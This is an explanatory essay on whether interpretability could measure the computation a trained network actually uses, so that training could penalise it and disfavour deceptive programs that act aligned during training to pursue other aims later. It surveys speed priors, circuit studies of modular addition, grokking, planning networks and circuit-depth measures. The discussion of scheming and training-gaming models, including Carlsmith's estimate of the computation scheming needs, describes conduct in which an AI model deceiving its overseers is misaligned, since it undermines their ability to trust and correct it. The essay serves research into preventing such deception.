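# Measuring and penalising the computation a neural network actually uses

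## What the proposal is, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training. The number of operations depends on the architecture (how many weights there are and how they connect) and the length of the input, but not on the values of the weights. Those values encode a procedure, the network's program, and one program may need much more of the available arithmetic than another. A program's effective computation is the part of that arithmetic it needs for a task, and the amount depends on the measure used, which must be stated.

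Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has tools that might estimate how much computation a network actually uses. If the estimate were good enough, developers could add it to the training objective as a penalty, to favour programs that compute less. In 2022, Paul Colognese suggested doing this to select against deceptive programs, which behave well in training in order to pursue a different aim later.

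### The arithmetic of a forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token in one forward pass from input to output. Most of the pass consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. This gives the usual rule of two operations per weight, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) and *CWM* (2025) both apply. A dense transformer uses all its weights on every token, so one with 7 billion weights, also called parameters, performs about 14 billion operations per token, whether the token is a closing bracket or the last digit of a long multiplication. Weights equal to zero don't reduce this number, because a dense matrix multiplication still carries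 out the multiplications by zero.

There is a second, smaller cost. Transformers compare tokens with one another, and these comparisons involve no weights. For a network with N weights in its matrices, L layers and vectors of width d, reading a text of n tokens, the estimate in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) comes to

C ≈ 2N + 2Lnd

operations per token, if the attention part of each layer has the same width d. *CWM* arrives at the same second term by counting the two matrix products inside attention and halving the result, since each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. With the usual proportions between the matrices, the second term is n/12d of the first. At a width of 4,096 and a text of 4,096 tokens it adds about 8%. It grows with the length of the text, and the content of the text makes no difference to it.

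Reasoning models use more computation on hard questions by generating more tokens before they answer. Each token still takes the same amount of computation for a given context length.

### Colognese's suggestion

Colognese wrote *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* during a training programme for alignment researchers, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. Most of the post is about training schemes that change how much computation a network receives. The suggestion to measure computation and penalise it directly takes up two sentences near the end.

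In the first sentence, Colognese observes that two programs may have different amounts of computation available to them even though their networks share an architecture. His example is a program with a small optimisation module (a part that searches among possible answers while the network runs) and many "hardcoded" features, which leave less room for such a search. In the second sentence, he suggests that better interpretability tools might make it possible to measure how much computation a program uses on its tasks, and that training could then optimise for fast programs directly. He names no tool or formula and reports no experiment. He explains in a footnote that he stays at a high level to avoid having to decide which notion of computation will matter in practice. Even his two sentences differ on this, moving from the computation a program has available to the computation it uses.

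Colognese wants such a penalty because deception takes extra computation. A deceptive program has to make plans, check whether it is still in training, and manipulate the training process where it can, none of which improves its performance on the task. An honest program that performs equally well could skip all of this. Training that favours programs that use less computation, particularly on average over the training inputs, should therefore put the deceptive program at a disadvantage. Colognese concedes that the fastest program that performs well might still be deceptive.

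### The objection from fixed runtime

The main difficulty, as the arithmetic above shows, is that every setting of the weights takes the same number of operations, so it is hard to see what "fast" could mean. The machine learning researcher Nora Belrose made this objection in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay she co-wrote against the claim that training will tend to produce scheming AIs because there are more ways to be a schemer than not. Her opponents in the thread drew on idealised theories of learning that rank programs by length or running time. Belrose replied that speed priors are inapplicable because deep learning searches over the parameters of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and runtime, rather than over programs or circuits of varying size. Her opponents answered that the theory is easy to adapt to algorithms of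 a fixed size, and she asked for an example.

How far the objection applies depends on what "speed prior" means, and the term has two uses. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the Speed Prior in 2000, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, as a probability distribution over strings of data. It assigns each string a probability before any evidence is seen, assuming that some computation produced the string. It gives the most weight to strings that a fast program can produce, whereas earlier theories favoured strings with a short program. Schmidhuber's later *The New AI* states the underlying postulate that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t.

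*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains the construction with a monkey at a keyboard. The monkey first has to type out a maximum running time and then a program. If the program has not halted when the time is up, its output counts as empty. Long programs are improbable because the monkey must hit more keys correctly, and slow programs are improbable because they need a larger time limit. Under the formula given there, a program of ℓ bits that computes a string in t steps adds

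2^(−2ℓ) / t

to the probability of that string. Doubling the running time halves the contribution, and each extra bit of length divides it by four. The Speed Prior thus penalises length as well as time.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, broadened the term "speed prior" to mean essentially any distribution that puts low probability on strings that are not efficiently computable. They also proved that Schmidhuber's version is not computable in polynomial time, which rules out evaluating it at every step of training.

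The alignment literature uses the phrase more loosely. Colognese applies it to any training process that favours programs using less computation. The bias then ranks the programs that one network could encode, and it need not be based on a formal distribution. A review of this literature from the end of 2022, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, opens by cautioning that it is unclear how directly these notions, which theorists define for Turing machines and logic circuits, carry over to neural networks.

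Against the formal version Belrose is right. Suppose one applies Schmidhuber's formula to the possible weight settings of one transformer and takes t to be the number of operations that the hardware performs. Then t is the same for all of them, the factor 1/t cancels, and the formula no longer ranks anything by speed. The same thing happens to a naive penalty. Let the training loss be

loss = task loss + λ × C

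where C is the operation count and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For inputs of a given length C is a constant. Adding it raises the loss of every program by the same amount, so the gradient does not change and training ends up exactly where it would have ended up anyway.

Some researchers dispute the claim that theories about programs don't apply to networks of fixed size. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. He argues, with what he admits is a lot of hand waving, that fitting a large network to data can be a crude approximation of this method, provided that the network can act roughly like a general-purpose computer with limited resources. The architecture is then the machine, and the weights are the program.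 *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, the slides of a talk, announces a related result for Bayesian learning, an idealised form of training: even a network with far more parameters than it needs will favour functions that a small circuit can implement. If these arguments hold, it is reasonable to speak of larger and smaller programs inside one architecture, but they support a bias towards small programs, which is different from a bias towards fast ones.

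Belrose accepts that networks have what could be called a simplicity bias. Randomly chosen initial weights tend to give functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes. This does not help Colognese much either, because the bias is towards certain functions, meaning ways of matching outputs to inputs. It does not favour either of two programs that compute the same function using different amounts of computation.

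The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith offers a calculation that assumes a fixed amount of computation per input. He imagines a network of 1,000 layers that can carry out somewhat under 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If a scheming program needs ten of those steps to work out that it should behave well for now, about 0.1% of the computation is unavailable for the task. The estimate is hazy, as he says, but the reasoning is sound, because steps used for scheming can't also be used for the task. Ordinary training may already exert pressure against scheming in this way, through slightly worse performance, but the calculation doesn't give developers anything to add to a loss function.

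The proposal needs a quantity that differs between two settings of the weights while the architecture stays the same. Effective computation is the only candidate. The hardware performs 14 billion operations with either setting, so the claim has to be that one program depends on more of them than the other. Several of Colognese's own training schemes do change the architecture, so that the operation count itself varies.

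The reply is therefore only as good as its measure. "Depends on" must be defined precisely enough to compute, and the resulting number must track the work the program does. Training will lower any number that a developer puts into the loss. If there is a way to lower it while the program still does the same work, training may well find that way first.

### A small transformer as an example

The terms used in measuring effective computation are easiest to learn on a network small enough to describe in full. The example here is an imaginary two-layer transformer of width 64 that continues strings of letters, with one letter per token.

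At each position in the string, the network keeps a vector of 64 numbers called the residual stream. The vector begins as an encoding of the letter at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the second layer, an output map turns the vector into a prediction of the next letter. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a later layer can use what an earlier one added.

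A layer's attention heads move information between positions, and its feed-forward block then works on each position separately. A head at one position gives weights to the earlier positions according to what their vectors contain, and copies information from those with high weights. The example network has two heads per layer, and its feed-forward blocks have an inner width of 256. Without the input and output maps, each layer has 4 × 64² + 2 × 64 × 256 = 49,152 weights, and the two layers together have 98,304. A forward pass therefore takes about 197,000 operations per letter, plus a little for attention.

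The network now receives the string K R T K. The last time K appeared, R came next, so R is a sensible continuation. We assume that training has produced the following program. One head in the first layer writes, at every position, which letter came just before, so the position of R carries the information "preceded by K". At the final K, one head in the second layer attends to that position and copies the letter there, R. The other two heads and both feed-forward blocks contribute nothing to this task.

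A researcher who has only the weights has to find all this out by experiment. The simplest experiment is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value such as its average over many strings, and seeing what changes. The network still predicts R if she ablates one of the idle heads, but not if she ablates the first-layer head that the network uses.

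She can use ablation to find out whether a component matters, but to learn what information it carries she needs an interchange intervention, which replaces the component's activation (its output on the present input) with its activation on another input. She might run the network on K M T K, record the working second-layer head's output at the last position, and insert that into the run on K R T K. The prediction changes from R to M, so this head carries the letter to be copied. For the first-layer head, she could take its output at the second position of J R T K, where the preceding letter is J, and insert it at the same position in the original run. The final K then has no match to attend to, which is good evidence that the first-layer head carries the identity of the preceding letter.

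The two working heads form a circuit, a subset of the network's components that suffices for the task under a stated test. Here the test could be to ablate everything outside the subset at once and check that the network still predicts the right letter. (In complexity theory, and in the talk on Bayesian learning, a circuit is a network of elementary operations considered as a whole. Interpretability researchers use the word for a part of a larger network.)

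Once the circuit is known, we can make a first estimate of effective computation. Each head has 4 × 64 × 32 = 8,192 weights, so the circuit's two heads have 16,384, a sixth of the network's total. The program needs only the circuit's operations, about 33,000 of the 197,000 that the hardware performs for each letter. Another network of the same shape might give the same answers using all four heads and both feed-forward blocks, and by this count it would use six times as much computation. But both programs need both layers, so a penalty on depth would treat them as equally fast.

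## Why networks of one architecture can do different amounts of work

In the example network, two heads did all the work, and we assumed that training had left the other components idle. Real training can leave capacity idle or fill it in several ways, and the amount of work a network does depends only partly on which algorithm it runs.

A whole layer can be nearly idle when what it adds to the residual stream is close to zero or lies in directions that no later layer uses. A later section covers how much of their depth language models leave unused.

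Duplicate components take up capacity without adding anything new. If two attention heads copy the same letter, the network needs only one of them. Duplicates also mislead a researcher who ablates one component at a time, because whichever head she removes, the other still supplies the letter, so neither seems to matter. Duplication can still be useful when the copies are imperfect, because they can correct one another's errors.

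A program can also store answers instead of calculating them. Addition modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) has 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A table needs an entry for each pair it covers, while a method of calculation stays the same size. Looking up an answer may still take fewer successive steps than calculating it. In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, Colognese warns that the program that uses the least computation on its training tasks might resemble a lookup table and fail on new inputs.

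His example of two programs in one architecture contrasts hardcoded features with an optimisation module, or fixed rules with search. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so five successive steps of search need five layers, each with its own copy of the step. A recurrent network avoids this copying by applying the same weights repeatedly. Hardcoded rules can sit side by side in one layer, so they tend to use width where search uses depth. Which program uses less computation therefore depends on what one counts.

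### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have compared algorithms most closely in small networks trained on modular addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a transformer trained on this task finds its answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then described a network that seemed to use another method. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Whichever method the networks used, training had arranged the 59 numbers around circles, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency.

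The clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when working out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. It gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest for the right answer. To add angles the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and the attention mechanism can do this.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

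cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can identify the line using absolute values, which its feed-forward neurons compute easily, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because it is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

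The pizza network made up for this by using several circles at once. With one circle it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. It reached 100% with three further circles, spaced so that numbers on opposite sides of an earlier circle are close together. The clock network reached 100% with three circles. By number of circles, the pizza network does more work. But it doesn't have to multiply its inputs, and both networks have a single layer, so other counts might well rank them differently. Zhong and colleagues set out to classify algorithms and did not measure how much computation they use.

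The two designs also differed slightly in their attention. The pizza network had constant attention, which gave every position the same weight whatever the input, while the clock network learned its attention in the usual way. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained many networks with attention set between the two. The networks shifted from pizzas to clocks as more of the attention was learned, and wider networks needed more learned attention to make the shift. Many networks were neither pizzas nor clocks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by the criterion used, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers.

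A later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. Its analysis grouped the feed-forward neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group together. In both a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks from different random starts and found that the two kinds of attention gave almost the same distribution of neurons.

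They support this by proving that if the input to each neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and the offsets of the two waves follow the same distribution, the clock representation cannot arise at that stage. This is a strong reply to the 2023 paper for one-layer networks, where the assumption about neuron inputs seems to hold. It holds less well in the higher layers of deeper transformers, where McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found neurons with more complicated inputs.

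Even if all these networks do run one algorithm, they don't all do the same amount of work. McCracken and colleagues describe the shared algorithm as follows: each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network chooses the candidate with the most support across frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used every available frequency, which for n = 59 means 29. With a learned embedding, networks of the same depth used only a handful, between three and seven in earlier studies, and adding layers reduced the number too. A theorem in the same paper explains why so few can be enough. If m frequencies are drawn at random, and

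m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm, where m is the highest possible score. For n = 59, a probability of 0.9 and a lead of a tenth of the maximum, the bound comes to about 4.6, so five frequencies suffice. A network with 29 has almost six times as many and gets a larger lead in return. McCracken and colleagues don't know why training goes from one solution to the other. The networks they compare differ in their input stage or depth, so this is evidence about one algorithm at two sizes rather than about two programs in exactly the same architecture.

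### Memorising and generalising circuits

Grokking provides the best evidence on the difference between networks that store answers and networks that calculate them. A network groks when it fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then learns to handle the new ones after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between memorising and generalising circuits. The network learns memorising circuits quickly and generalising circuits slowly, but generalising circuits need smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that grows with the squared size of the weights, therefore shifts the network towards generalising circuits.

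The theory predicts a critical amount of data at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient, because each new example gives the memorising circuit more to store, whereas the generalising circuit already handles it. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to keep their outputs equally strong as the data grew, while networks that had learned the general method did not. The researchers then took networks that had grokked and trained them further on a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero. The strength of weight decay did not change this threshold. Near the critical amount, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with partial generalisation, one of them at 83% accuracy.

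"Efficiency" in this theory means output per unit of weight size, which is not a measure of computation. Halving every weight in a circuit leaves the number of operations unchanged. The memorising and generalising circuits also sit in the same single layer, so this experiment gives no reason to call either one faster. The number of active components did differ in another task, sparse parity, where a network must tell whether a few chosen input bits contain an odd number of ones. William Merrill and colleagues found in 2023 that a sparse subnetwork produced the answers that generalised, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes the competing memorising circuit as dense. In that task, switching from memorising to generalising probably does reduce computation, at least when measured by the number of active components.

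One network can contain both kinds of circuit. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies arithmetic with some deliberately wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. It separates the strongest frequency, which carries the general rule, from the remaining frequencies, which carry the memorised part. Such a network has learned the general rule but still uses some of its capacity to store the wrong labels.

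The program that training finds depends heavily on the amount of data, as the critical threshold shows, and also on regularisation. Across 297 runs that grokked, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) estimates that the time until generalisation begins varies with weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the weight decay would shorten it by about 36%. The time varies even more steeply with the share of the data used for training.

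Size matters in a less obvious way. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many widths on modular division, with ten random starts for each setting. One might expect a network to memorise as soon as it has room for the data. In fact many networks with enough room generalised straight away. Song and Ye timed each process separately, using random labels for memorising, and found that grokking begins at roughly the size where memorising becomes the faster of the two. In their fit, the number of epochs (passes through the data) needed to memorise is about

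12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the data would fill. At f = 0.5 this gives some 3,100 epochs and at f = 0.1 only about 37. A large network is therefore more likely to pass through memorising first, even though it could represent the general method just as well.

The random seed also affects how much work a network does. Varma and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between generalising circuits trained from different seeds. They suspect that each seed leads the network to use different frequencies, so that the same algorithm varies in efficiency. Circuit size varies in a similar way, as later sections describe, and equally accurate networks can need different numbers of components.

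The effect of training length is harder to summarise, because weight decay doesn't fully explain why networks come to generalise. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while their weights kept growing. Varma and colleagues had acknowledged that such cases exist, and they suggest that gradient descent has a bias similar to weight decay's. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that after very long training without weight decay, networks lost the ability to generalise although their data had not changed. Varma and colleagues' theory does not predict this result. So longer training does not reliably lead to the calculating program, and a developer who measures effective computation once may find a different program later.

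### Look-ahead and planning in games

Colognese's optimisation module is useful for playing games, though not for modular addition. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible continuations, but the paper studies the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass and treats each square of the board as a token.

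Interchange interventions showed that in some positions the network's choice of move depended heavily on activations at the squares where later moves of the best line would land. Certain attention heads carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions that had a single best line according to the network. In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead, though the network's lookahead varied greatly with the position.

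This is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on fixed rules alone, but much weaker evidence about how much computation it uses. The look-ahead runs inside a fixed number of layers, and nobody has compared this network with an equally strong one of the same shape that plays only by fixed rules. If such a network existed, it might need more components to store its rules than this one needs to look ahead.

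The amount of computation a network does is easier to see in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues trained recurrent networks on it in 2019 and found that they solved more levels when given extra steps of computation before acting. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, confirmed this and found that in difficult positions the network often walked the player in circles, which gave it more steps before it had to commit to a push. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in the activations of such a network and changed its behaviour by editing them. During training, the network began forming plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra steps.

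Here the extra work is real arithmetic, since every additional step runs the whole network again, and one can count it without interpretability tools. The work is also useful. A penalty on the number of steps would discourage the pacing, but the network would probably solve fewer hard levels.

### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

The dispute over clocks and pizzas took two years and a lot of mathematics, even though the task was simple. For larger networks, it would help to be able to tell whether two of them run the same algorithm without working out what the algorithm is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes such a test. It defines an interpretation as a high-level description of the procedure a network follows, and treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements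 the other.

No one can list all those networks, so the test uses samples. It makes variants of two networks by altering components outside each network's circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then measures how well a linear map can turn the activations of one network into those of another. If the two networks have different interpretations, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they have the same interpretation, each should be equally likely to resemble either one more closely. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, runs from 0, when a network's own variants are always closer, to 1, when neither comparison has an advantage.

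They first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and turned each program into 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

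The next test used language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that each family uses a consistent circuit for this task and that the two circuits differ. Congruity scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. Someone also has to find the circuit before making the variants, which limits how much labour the method saves.

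Two networks can do different amounts of work even when their score is high. The test excludes components outside the circuit by design, however much they compute, and circuits with the same interpretation can differ in size. Pythia-2.8B has about 17 times as many weights as Pythia-160M, and by this test they share an interpretation on this task. But Curt Tigges and colleagues, whose 2024 study identified the Pythia circuits, found that the larger models need more components to carry out the same procedure.

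## Deciding what to count as computation

The comparisons so far have used counts of circles, frequencies, components and steps, and a program that looks efficient by one count can look inefficient by another. Complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, defines several such counts exactly. On a small problem, one can work them all out by hand and see where they conflict.

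Alignment researchers use the term "speed prior" for several of these counts. Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) applies it to a class of biases, some based on the size and depth of logic circuits and others on the running time and description length of Turing machines.

### The candidates

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. Its running time is the number of steps it takes before it halts, which depends on the machine's design. A machine with one tape needs on the order of N log N steps to check that a string of length N consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, while a machine with two tapes needs only on the order of N.

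A logic circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which computes a simple function, such as AND or OR, from input bits or the outputs of earlier gates. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, with a separate processor for every gate, a circuit could run in time proportional to its depth. Depth therefore measures serial work, which has to happen in sequence, while size also includes work that can happen in parallel.

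A circuit's size and depth are the same for every input, but the number of active gates (those that output 1) varies. Complexity theorists call the highest number of active gates on any input the circuit's energy complexity. *New Bounds for Energy Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Dinesh, Otiv and Sarma, 2018) traces some of the interest in this measure to neuroscience. In circuits whose gates behave somewhat like neurons, it corresponds to the number of neurons firing.

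For language models, one can also count the tokens a model generates before it answers. Each token takes a full forward pass, so this count reflects arithmetic that the hardware actually performs.

### The parity of six bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A single XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, because it outputs 1 exactly when its inputs differ. For six bits, several designs are possible.

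A chain takes the XOR of the first two bits, then the XOR of that result with the third bit, and so on. It has 5 gates, and each gate after the first needs the output of the one before it. A tree takes the XOR of each of three pairs of bits and combines the three results with two more gates. A lookup table has 32 detectors, one for each string with odd parity. Each detector is an AND gate that outputs 1 only for its own string, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any detector does. In this first comparison, AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs, and we don't count negations of input bits.

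| Count | Chain | Tree | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 5 | 5 | 33 |
| Depth | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Most gates active on any string | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Average number of active gates over all 64 strings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The lookup table is by far the largest design, but also the shallowest and least active. At most one detector is active on any string, and nothing is active on strings with even parity. The chain and the tree have the same size and average activity, but the tree is shallower. A language model that wrote out every intermediate result of the chain or the tree would generate four tokens before its answer, but it would need none if it had memorised the answers.

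Each of the three designs is as small as its type allows. Connecting six bits to one output takes at least five two-input gates. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (Golovnev, Kulikov and Williams, 2018) notes that a circuit of two-input gates that depends on all n bits needs a depth of at least log₂ n, which rounds up to 3 for six bits. Every detector in the lookup table has to examine all six bits, because flipping a bit that it ignored would change the parity without changing the detector's output. Each detector therefore recognises only one string, and *Separating Circuits* (2021) proves that parity on n bits needs 2^(n−1) of them.

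For 60 bits, the chain would have 59 gates and the lookup table more than 500 million billion. A little extra depth reduces this number a great deal. If a circuit has d layers of AND and OR gates, with d at least 2, its size for parity must be at least about

2^(c × n^(1/(d−1)))

for long strings, where c is a constant that depends on d. Johan Håstad proved this bound in 1986, and Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, gives a proof that a computer has checked. Going from two layers to three replaces n in the exponent with √n. A penalty on depth alone can therefore favour circuits that are enormously larger, at least where nothing else limits their size. A trained network does have such a limit, since its layers have a fixed width.

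The choice of gates also matters. Without XOR among the basic two-input gates, the smallest circuit for parity has 3(n−1) gates, according to *Some Results on the Circuit Complexity of Bounded Width Circuits and Nondeterministic Circuits* (2018). For six bits, that means 15 gates instead of 5. If each negation requires a NOT gate and these gates count too, the lookup table goes from least active to most active. On the string 100000, 7 gates are active: five NOT gates, one detector and the OR gate. Dinesh and colleagues prove that no depth-2 circuit can compute parity with a lower maximum number of active gates.

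### Running time and description length

A program's description length is the amount of information it takes to write it down. Yonadav Shavit (2022), in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, measures it for Turing machines by counting states, the internal settings that determine what the machine does next. To compute the parity of six bits, a machine needs only two states while it reads, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A machine that works like the lookup table must remember every bit it has read, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 states. Both machines can answer after reading six bits, so they take the same time even though their description lengths differ.

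The two-state machine can also handle longer strings, whereas a chain of gates needs another gate for every extra bit. Hubinger observes that the number of gates is a kind of description length, so a penalty on circuit size favours short descriptions as well as less work. He sees this as an advantage because running time alone cannot define a probability distribution over Turing machines, since infinitely many of them halt within any given number of steps. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) likewise presents its prior, which penalises both running time and description length, as a new measure of simplicity.

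A program with a shorter description sometimes takes longer to run. Hubinger imagines a program that learns to simulate spheres bouncing in a box. The program with the shortest description checks every pair of spheres for collisions, which means 4,950 checks for 100 spheres. If each sphere only ever met six neighbours during training, another program could store a list of 300 pairs and check only those. It would run faster but have a longer description, and it would fail once the spheres began to mix. Hubinger suggests that sufficiently varied training data might prevent this failure.

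Search shortens a program's description but takes more time. Shavit contrasts it with a lookup table of answers, which is fast but long. Colognese's argument against deception concerns time, and he concedes in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* that simple programs may be more likely to be deceptive. A developer who mistakenly measured description length instead of time might therefore strengthen the bias that Colognese wants to counteract.

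### Lookup tables and depth

Hubinger also argues that a strong enough penalty on either circuit depth or Turing-machine time produces a lookup table. A commenter under his post accepts this for Turing machines but not for circuit depth. The parity table has a depth of 2 only because its gates can have any number of inputs. With two inputs per gate, each detector becomes a tree of AND gates with depth 3, and combining the 32 detectors takes a tree of OR gates with depth 5, so the total depth is 8, more than the chain's. If the detectors share no gates, the number of gates rises from 33 to 191.

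Activity rises too, because many detectors now match part of the string. If each detector is built from two-input ANDs arranged like the XOR tree, 32 gates are active on every string with odd parity, up from 2. A better design builds the patterns one bit at a time and shares their common parts. Dinesh and colleagues show that a circuit of this kind can compute any function of n bits with at most 3n − 1 active gates, including NOT gates, which is 17 for six bits.

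In general, the depth of a lookup table grows with the logarithm of its number of entries. The commenter's example is a function that returns the last bit of a number. A direct circuit for this function has the same depth however long the number is, while the table gets deeper as it grows, so a penalty on depth would favour the circuit. But a million entries add only about 20 layers, so the penalty would still favour a table for a function that takes thousands of steps to calculate.

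One remedy is to limit size as well. A table that covers every n-bit input has size exponential in n and depth proportional to n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by considering only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. They acknowledge that other unreasonable circuits might still qualify, and suggest that experts could decide which circuits to consider.

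The commenter under Hubinger's post proposes counting the time signals spend in wires. In the simplest version, gates sit in three-dimensional space and take constant time, wires take time proportional to their length, and nothing may overlap. A signal that travels for a time t can only reach a volume proportional to t³, so a lookup in a table with n entries takes time at least proportional to the cube root of n. If the circuit also has to get rid of its heat, the commenter estimates the square root instead. Ignoring constant factors, a lookup in a table with a million entries then takes 100 or 1,000 units of time, compared with 20 layers when wires take no time.

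Asked how this differed from a penalty on circuit size, the commenter replied that under a size penalty, a circuit ten times as deep would score better if it had one fewer gate. A penalty on wires would usually favour the shallower circuit. It would also tend to favour two simple circuits over one complicated circuit of about the same total size, because the simple circuits are easier to lay out. The idea is hard to apply directly to a transformer because its wiring is the same for every setting of the weights. Someone would first have to extract a circuit that represents the network's program.

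### Serial and parallel work in a network

To measure a neural network's depth, one must first decide what counts as a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, and gates that apply a function to one number. A sum of n numbers then has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the three sets of connections contribute 2, 4 and 3 to the depth, for a total of 9. For Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, they calculate by hand a depth of at most 11,662 at the maximum text length. Their automatic calculator gives 14,856 because it misses shortcuts such as including an added constant in a sum the network already computes.

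Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. If written reasoning is interpretable, each token of it ends one opaque stretch and begins another. A model that writes out the intermediate results of a parity calculation therefore does more serial work in total, but it can keep the opaque stretches short. The measured depth depends heavily on which steps count as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary Gemma 4 model with DiffusionGemma, which produces a block of tokens together and refines it over several passes. The upper bound on DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times the ordinary model's if the intermediate versions of the block are not interpretable, and 1.1 times if they are.

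Neither version of depth could serve as a penalty on wasteful programs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network as the smallest depth of any circuit, within the size limit, that computes the same function. By design, this depth does not depend on how the network computes the function. The chain and the tree for parity therefore have the same depth, as do an honest program and a deceptive one that give the same outputs on all inputs. Finding the smallest depth is also probably intractable, so the researchers calculate upper bounds. These bounds depend only on the architecture, so they are useful for comparing architectures but are the same for every setting of the weights. Belrose's objection about fixed runtime therefore applies to them in full.

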